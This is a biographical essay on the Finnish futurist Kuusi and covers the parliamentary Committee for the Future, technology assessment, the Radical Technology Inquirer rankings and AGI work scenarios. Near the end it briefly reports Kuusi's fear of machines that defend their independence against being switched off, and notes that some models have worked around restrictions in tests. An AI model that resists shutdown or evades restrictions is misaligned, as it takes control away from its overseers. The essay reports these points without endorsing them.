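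The final report sorted the opinions into six groups: prominent gene experts, more specialised gene experts, researchers who had worked at the NIH, stem cell researchers, philosophers and theologians, and financial experts. None of the groups represented patients or the people whose genetic information the centre would hold, so Kasvi's complaint about missing citizens applies strongly here. The rule about including a dissenter did not solve this, because a geneticist who disagrees with other geneticists may still benefit from a national gene centre.

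The Committee wanted a wider public discussion of the centre, so Sitra paid for a book, which Kuusi published in 2004 as "Gene Information Belongs to Everybody" (title translated). Television, radio and newspapers gave it a lot of attention. In 2005, Kuusi wrote that the book's proposals had led to preparatory work in the public administration. It is unclear whether this work produced a centre.

Kuusi then ran the Committee's main assessment for 2004–2007, on Finnish health care, and helped to write a preliminary report in 2004. An Argument Delphi followed in early 2005, and he hoped to add Finland's first parliamentary consensus conference. In the Committee for the Future's 2011 review, Kuusi and two colleagues admitted that the assessment had overlapped with the work of Parliament's social affairs and health committee, but argued that the project's longer time span and different methods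 prevented real duplication.

### The unit Kuusi wanted

To address the lack of quality control, Kuusi proposed a permanent unit for both technology assessment and foresight. Its staff would follow all the main fields of technology and know the leading developers personally. Members of Parliament could approach the staff informally, and the unit would also serve ministries, companies and the public. He considered the absolute minimum to be the staff POST had in 2000: a director, three full-time scientific advisers and a secretary. By 2003, POST had grown to nine people.

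He wanted one unit to cover everything because he expected computing, materials, biotechnology and energy technology to merge. An expert in only one of them would miss developments where the fields meet. This is a good argument for a broad staff, but such a staff made the plan expensive for a parliament spending €130,000 a year.

In a second preface to the report, Antti Hautamäki, a director at Sitra, named the likely hosts as the Finland Futures Research Centre, the Systems Analysis Laboratory at the Helsinki University of Technology, VTT's technology studies unit and VATT. Kuusi had also suggested Sitra and Tekes, the national technology agency, for their wide knowledge of technology, but both mainly funded research rather than carrying it out. Hautamäki ruled out a permanent role for Sitra because funding permanent organisations did not fit its task of trying new things. Parliament would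 therefore have had to replace Sitra's money before it could expand anything.

Finland's earlier attempts to establish technology assessment had failed. In *Promoting Technology Assessment in Finland* (c. 1995), Seppälä and Lemola trace the problem to the country's first report on the subject, from 1976, which left open whether the prime minister's office or the Ministry of Trade and Industry should be responsible for assessment. Later plans for research units also failed. Seppälä and Lemola call the promotion of technology the "strong line" of Finnish policy and the study of its effects the "weak line". Technology programmes could build on existing institutions, but hardly any institution had an interest in assessment.

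Nobody seems to have built Kuusi's unit during his time with the Committee. The 2011 review describes only a small secretariat with permanent experts. The Committee planned to work more closely with the Finland Futures Research Centre, one of Kuusi's candidate hosts for the unit, and to form a pool of professors who would help with studies and contacts. The Centre would thus have taken on part of the unit's role, but in a much looser form.

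Funding had not improved either. If Parliament paid the special expert's monthly fee throughout 2011, the Committee had about €133,000 that year, almost exactly what Parliament had spent on assessment a decade earlier, but without Sitra's contribution. It is unclear whether anyone has set up such a unit since.

### Governments and their rivals

In 2022 the Committee asked experts to suggest subjects for the first world summit of parliamentary committees for the future, and Kuusi returned to the question of how such a committee survives. He based his answer on years of asking politicians and officials in other countries why their parliaments had never created a committee like Finland's, or had tried one and given up.

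He concluded that by far the most important reason was that governments suspected the committee would challenge their policies. Where parliaments had tried such a committee and failed, as in South Korea, this suspicion had led to restrictions that made the work uninteresting to members. In 2011 he and two colleagues had feared that members in Finland would lose interest too.

Kuusi thought Finland's committee had lasted mainly because it had a working division of labour with the government. In the early 2000s, almost any Finnish parties could imagine governing together, which gave them a reason to discuss the future constructively. Rising politicians also formed networks on the committee that helped them later as ministers.

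The 2011 review supports much of this. It mentions the Committee's duty to answer the government's reports on the future, and that a considerable share of ministers had once been Committee members. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired the Committee from 2003 to 2007, later became finance minister, and the title of one of the Committee's reports was included in the government programme. But Kuusi co-wrote this part of the review, so it is not an independent check.

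The Finnish history fits his main claim less well, because the Committee met resistance inside Parliament in 1995 and again in 1999. Rivalry between committees and attachment to parliamentary tradition could therefore matter as much as a nervous government. Kuusi gives no dates or names for South Korea, so his explanation of that failure relies only on his own account.

Miettinen and colleagues suggest another reason why the Finnish arrangement caused so little conflict. They found that technology assessment had never been an important political issue in Finland and that only a few members cared about developing it. A government has little to fear from such work. But a committee can become so harmless that its own members lose interest, which Kuusi says happened in South Korea.

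He also proposed that the cooperating committees declare their shared values, including at least tolerance of different views and respect for human rights. He did not want the European Union to lecture African countries, but he thought that even countries under authoritarian rule should accept these values as long-term goals, and that a committee for the future could be a first step. He does not discuss the problem that a strict declaration would exclude the parliaments he hoped to influence, while an authoritarian government could sign a vague one without changing anything.

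Others who knew the Committee well had more basic doubts. In *Asiantuntijalausunnot*, the Finnish Parliament's compilation of the experts' replies, the Committee's first chair, Eero Paloheimo, asks whether committees for the future affect how the world changes.

The summit took place in Helsinki in October 2022. According to the Committee's preface to *Tärkeimmät tulevaisuuskysymykset tulevaisuusvaliokuntien maailmankokoukselle* (2022), the summit's closing statement was about continuing the meetings. The preface does not mention a declaration of values. The Committee had also chosen five questions of its own to put to the other committees, none of them about relations with governments. The first was how humanity could direct its technology towards solving global problems, and it drew on the Committee's studies of radical technologies, a series that Kuusi had helped to write.

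## Radical technologies and artificial intelligence

In 2012 the Committee for the Future asked Kuusi and the futurist Risto Linturi for a way to anticipate which new technologies could change society. They created the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI), and the Committee has based its technology surveys on it since 2013.

Linturi, Höyssä, Kuusi and a fourth co-author (2022) explain the 2018 version in *Radical Technology Inquirer*. They argue that studies of a single industry miss much of what will change it, because technologies often mature in other industries first. Mobile phones, for example, greatly advanced the lithium battery before carmakers took it seriously.

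### From news to a ranking

The RTI starts with news of scientific and technical breakthroughs. Members of a Finnish-language social media group post links to it and discuss what the breakthroughs could lead to. For the 2018 report, the group had up to 2,600 members, and the authors kept 1,600 links that 213 of them had suggested. The links led to about 400 sources, almost all in English. Many were popular science sites, which are easier to read and access than journals.

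The authors sorted this material into 100 "anticipated radical technologies", a round number they chose because it is easy to communicate. Each covers several possible solutions to the same problem, such as "autonomous cars and trucks", so they do not have to guess which company or design will win. A technology qualifies if it has had a recent breakthrough or shows clear signs of spreading, and if it could mature by 2037.

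Linturi and Kuusi also divided society into 20 "global value-producing networks", each covering an area of human need, such as passenger transport, health care or power structures. Linturi started from an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and listings like the Yellow Pages. He assigned each type of organisation to the need it mainly serves, placing churches under meaning in life, for example, and added a network only when an organisation didn't fit any existing one. For each network, they describe the dominant way of meeting the need and a challenger. In passenger transport, driverless vehicle services challenge public transport and private cars with drivers. They expect both the dominant and the challenging models to exist side by side in 2037.

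The 100 technologies and 20 networks form 2,000 pairs. Each pair gets a score and a short statement of what the technology could do in that network.

| Score | What the mature technology would do in the network |
|---|---|
| 0 | No tangible evidence of an effect |
| 1 | Bring enough benefit to be worth using |
| 3 | Change spending or income by €2–20, or time use by 1–10 hours, per person per year |
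| 5 | The same for €20–200 or 10–100 hours |
| 10 | Offer one way to make the challenger possible, and affect people by over €200 a year or at least one person in ten every week |
| 20 | Be indispensable to the challenger, with the same minimum effect |

Linturi and Kuusi gave the first scores. The social media group commented on them, as did 88 experts whom Finnish innovation organisations had invited to 12 workshops. Linturi and Kuusi then decided the final scores.

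They also rated each technology's maturity from 1, when researchers have shown in theory that it could work, to 7, when competing products are on sale and demand is growing. The final value is

anticipated total value = maturity × sum of the 20 network scores

### How neural networks came first

"Neural networks and deep learning" had the highest value in 2018. A neural network is a program of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units.

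| Score | Networks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, power structures | 80 |
| 10 | Passenger transport, logistics, food, exchange, health care, education and proof of skills, producing experiences | 70 |
| 5 | Manufacturing, built environment, remote impact, help with disabilities, safety and security, collaboration and trust, meaning in life | 35 |
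| 3 | Energy supply, materials | 6 |

The points add up to 191. The maturity rating was 5, for a technology that several well-funded companies are turning into products, so the total was 191 × 5 = 955. Autonomous cars and trucks came second with 670.

This lead was large enough to allow for some error, since neural networks would still have come first, with 764, if their maturity had been 4. The lower places are much less certain. "AI performing local work on a global basis" came fourth with 636, but raising one of its scores from 10 to 20 would have put it second. Linturi and colleagues call the order "merely indicative".

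Adding up scores across the networks favours technologies that are useful almost everywhere. Cloud computing scored 20 in none of the networks but totalled 399, whereas curing and preventing dementia scored 20 in health care but totalled only 132. The authors designed the system with the internet of 1993 in mind, when it was not yet essential to anything but could have been somewhat useful in most areas of life. The system is a good way to spot something like AI early, but a poor guide to what a government should pay for, since a cure for dementia might be worth more than better cloud storage.

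A technology can have a high value without being good for people. Lasers and ray guns, for example, received a point in logistics because they could disrupt traffic.

### Weaknesses and the authors' replies

The obvious weakness is that two people settled 2,000 scores. Linturi and colleagues accept this but reply that a 5 must mean the same in health care as in logistics, that no experts know every field well enough to ensure it, and that separate panels would need an unrealistic amount of time to learn about each other's subjects. This is a fair defence of having the same people score everything, but it does not show that their scores were accurate, and the article does not report how closely the two agreed before settling them.

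Relying on news creates another problem, because journalists prefer some subjects and companies advertise their successes. The authors say they checked facts where necessary, and that constant monitoring finds breakthroughs that a small group would never think to look for. But a large group can also have shared blind spots. Of the 213 people who suggested the chosen links, nearly all were Finnish and only 26 were women.

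The method also gives each technology a single maturity rating, although augmented-reality glasses, for example, may be nearly ready for maintenance work and far from ready for entertainment. The authors lacked the resources for 2,000 separate ratings, and argue that money spent on one use usually helps the others. The RTI also does not trace the steps between 2018 and 2037. The authors suggest that a model Kuusi had worked on with Martin Meyer, which describes how discoveries spread from one use to another, could fill this gap.

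Kuusi, Linturi and Ville Vähämäki, a member of Parliament, designed the principles. Linturi collected the material, turned the principles into a working procedure and was the sole or lead author of the reports. The RTI is therefore more Linturi's work than Kuusi's, though Kuusi shared the scoring. The article's fourth author, Maria Höyssä, was the Committee's senior adviser, so the article was written by insiders.

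### The reports of 2013, 2016 and 2018

Linturi, Kuusi and Toni Ahlqvist published the first report in Finnish in 2013. Kuusi and Anna-Leena Vasamo translated and updated it as *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (2015), number 11/2014 in the Committee's series. None of its 100 technologies is called artificial intelligence, but the report covers AI under headings such as self-driving cars, which got four stars, the highest rating. Speech recognition and translation got three, as did pattern recognition, and predictive analytics got two.

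Three years later Linturi alone reviewed what had happened since, in *Technological change 2013–2016* (2016). There were some clear misses, but on average the 25 technologies with the highest values in 2013 had matured faster than the rest, and the next 25 second fastest. The 2022 article suggests that technologies with many uses attract steadier investment, but does not test this. The result is encouraging, but Linturi was checking forecasts he had helped to make, and fashionable technologies produce more news of progress than obscure ones.

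The European Commission invited bids in 2016 for a European version. According to *The Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer*, from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the Finland Futures Research Centre led the group that carried it out.

By the second full report, AI had moved to the top of the ranking. The top ten included neural networks, autonomous vehicles, AI doing local work and, at number eight, speech recognition and interpreting. In the English edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, Linturi and Kuusi (2019) expected that by 2037 several technologies would each have more effect on organisations and daily life than the internet and smartphones.

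In the 2018 framework, the challengers of five networks involve AI. Robots using AI would compete with centrally controlled machines, and AI and crowdsourcing would compete with certified research and news as sources of information. AI would also help people learn independently of schools, compensate for disabilities and create entertainment.

The report includes 100 objectives for legislation and 200 new professions, arranged by network. The objectives were meant to make the technologies easier to adopt, which fits the Finnish emphasis on opportunities that Kuusi had noticed years before. In health care, for example, the authors thought that existing laws, organisations and professional skills did not suit a move towards self-diagnosis. They left it to politicians whether this move was desirable.

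Comparing 2013 with 2018, the authors found that the challengers had advanced fastest in transport, followed by work and its automation, and slowest in education and help for disabled people. They attributed the slow progress to entrenched institutions in education and to a lack of investment in technology for disabled people. The comparison is rough because the scoring changed completely between the two years.

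In *Emerging technologies and working life* (2021), Linturi and Kuusi applied the same 20 networks to employment and outlined how each transformation would change work. In the 2018 framework, the challenger to salaried employment is a mixture of cooperation, self-sufficiency and very small businesses.

### Kuusi on thinking machines

Kuusi (2016) set out his own view of AI in *Kuinka lähellä ollaan kognitiivisen tietojenkäsittelyn vallankumousta?*, an article for the Finnish futures journal *Futura*. He asked how close a revolution was in cognitive computing, the use of computers to model thought.

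He returned to the theory of learning in his dissertation, which divides things into three kinds. A fork can't learn. A radiator with a thermostat learns predictably, because turning the dial "teaches" it to give less heat. His wife is an "actor", whose learning he can't predict. If he asks her to bring the newspaper, she may refuse even if she has always brought it before, perhaps because she has heard something about him. Kuusi thought there were good grounds for asking whether machines that process human language already belonged with the actors. He wrote that in twenty years it would very probably be impossible to see them any other way.

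He saw two main routes to such machines. One was deep learning, in which a machine learns to recognise concepts in raw observations such as the pixels of a picture. The other was the approach used by IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large store of texts for the best answer.

In the summer of 2015, an IBM experiment convinced Kuusi that Watson was important. IBM's tool searched about 70,000 articles published before 2003 for enzymes that act on p53, a protein that helps suppress tumours. Researchers knew of 10 such enzymes in 2003 and 33 by 2013, and according to IBM, the tool found seven of the later ones in the old articles. When Kuusi looked at the method more closely, he saw that experts had helped interpret the results and could have drawn on what they had learned since 2003. He concluded that he had overestimated the advance.

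Kuusi now thought that only deep learning could lead to thinking comparable to human thought. Much depended on computing power, which had been doubling about every two years. He wrote that if this continued into the early 2020s, it might be enough for the decisive breakthrough.

He also wrote that people could lose control of machines. For now, they could stop a machine by cutting off its electricity, but he saw a clear future threat in machines that would aggressively defend their independent thinking and the actions that followed from it. He made no proposals to governments in this article. He did not discuss how to give machines goals that match human ones, either here or in his 2020 article on general AI.

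### General AI and work in 2050

Kuusi's later writing on AI concerns a Millennium Project study, begun in 2015, of what would happen to work by 2050. More than 300 people from 45 countries took part in the first survey, and over 450 commented on three draft scenarios. Kuusi and Sirkka Heinonen, a futures researcher at the University of Turku, described the results for Finnish readers in *Tulevaisuuspolkuja kapeasta tekoälystä vahvaan tekoälyyn* (2020).

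In all three scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can handle many kinds of tasks as a person can, is in general use by about 2050. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AGI arrives and whether governments introduce a basic income in time.

| Scenario | Development of AGI | Basic income | Work in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed development | Slower | Gradual and uneven | Of six billion workers, two billion are employees, two billion self-employed, one billion in subsistence work and one billion looking for work |
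| Political and economic turmoil | Fast | Too slow | One billion are employees, one billion self-employed and four billion in subsistence work or looking for work |
| Freedom and self-realisation | Fast | Worldwide | People no longer depend on a job for their basic income |

Panels then rated 94 proposed measures, with the scores converted to a scale of 1 to 10. Education scored highest, with 8.4 for teaching creativity, critical thinking and similar skills. Three proposals on basic income scored between 6.3 and 6.8. International standards and governance for the move to AGI scored 7.1, as did an independent national unit for technology foresight and assessment, much like the one Kuusi had wanted for Finland.

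Kuusi and Heinonen distrusted the panels' average scores, because a measure that divides people gets a middling score even if it later proves decisive. They thought the study had neglected climate change and population growth. They also read "basic income" more broadly than many supporters do. For them, it could be any income that does not depend on the world market, including one that requires people to study or do work organised by the state.

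They give no date of their own for AGI but warn that people tend to overestimate a breakthrough's early effects and underestimate its later ones. In the early 1980s, forecasters expected paper to disappear quickly from offices. Paper use fell only after 2000, and the decline surprised many paper companies.

They advised Finland to teach foresight, climate change and AI at every level of education, including how to prevent AI's ethical and safety risks. They also wanted Finland to develop personal AI assistants that could speak and eventually see. They worried that the European Union might restrict AI as it had restricted genetically modified crops, and that a ban on face recognition would prevent such assistants from learning alongside their owners. Kuusi and Heinonen (2022) presented the study in English, with their own critical remarks, in *Scenarios From Artificial Narrow Intelligence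 to Artificial General Intelligence*.

A year later Kuusi proposed a letter to Finland's foreign ministry about controlling AI, according to slides by Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*. Finland would ask the United Nations to make global control of AI a key theme of its 2024 Summit of the Future. A UN agency for AGI, perhaps chaired jointly by the United States and China, would deal with whether AGI's recommendations were transparent and trustworthy. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter. The proposal was a clear change from 2020, when one of his worries had been restrictive regulation.

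### His expectations and AI in 2026

The timing Kuusi suggested in 2016 looks good. Conversational AI came into wide use in the early 2020s, about when he thought there might be enough computing power. As of late 2026, AI agents can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

He was also right to lose confidence in Watson and favour deep learning. But today's language models combine his two routes, since they are deep neural networks that learn largely from human texts. Kuusi partly foresaw this when he wrote that texts already organised by human concepts gave machines a shortcut, much as they do for children.

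It is harder to say whether these models are "actors" in his sense. Their users often can't predict what they will do, and some models have worked around restrictions in tests, which makes his concern about control much less speculative. But a model's underlying network usually stops changing once training ends, so it does not keep learning as his wife does. His deadline for settling the question is 2036.

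The Millennium Project's study gave 2050 as the date for general AI, which now looks late for work done on a computer. The project had already moved towards earlier dates by 2023, when Heinonen and Pättikangas reported that AGI could arrive within ten to twenty years. The physical changes in the scenarios are further away. In the mixed scenario, by 2050 most cars drive themselves and old people commonly have personal robots. Neither is true in 2026.

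In the 2022 article, Kuusi and his co-authors rejected using AI to do the RTI's scoring. They expected, wrongly as it soon turned out, that AI would be weak at understanding social needs and even weaker at imagining new ways to meet them.

### The 2026 edition

Four years later, two of those authors helped to write *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), an RTI report produced for the Committee with generative AI. Höyssä was a co-author, but Kuusi was not. One aim was to find out how far AI could support the whole process under explicit rules.

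The new edition still has 100 technologies, 20 networks with dominant and challenger ways of meeting each need, ratings for maturity and impact, and a twenty-year horizon, which now extends to 2045. The technologies fall into 12 groups instead of 10.

The report's form has changed more. Its appendices are over 2,000 pages long, and Björkroth and colleagues designed them mainly for AI systems to read. Linturi made a version of ChatGPT that answers questions from the material, and readers can also load the files into another AI model. The authors warn that answer quality depends on the model.

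Two people had done all the scoring so that every field would be judged on the same scale. AI could help with this because one model can score every field, but it could also repeat the same mistake across hundreds of pairs. The appendices give reasons and source references, so people can check individual entries, but few will read 2,000 pages. Members of Parliament who rely on a chatbot to explain the report would be using AI to check work that AI helped produce.
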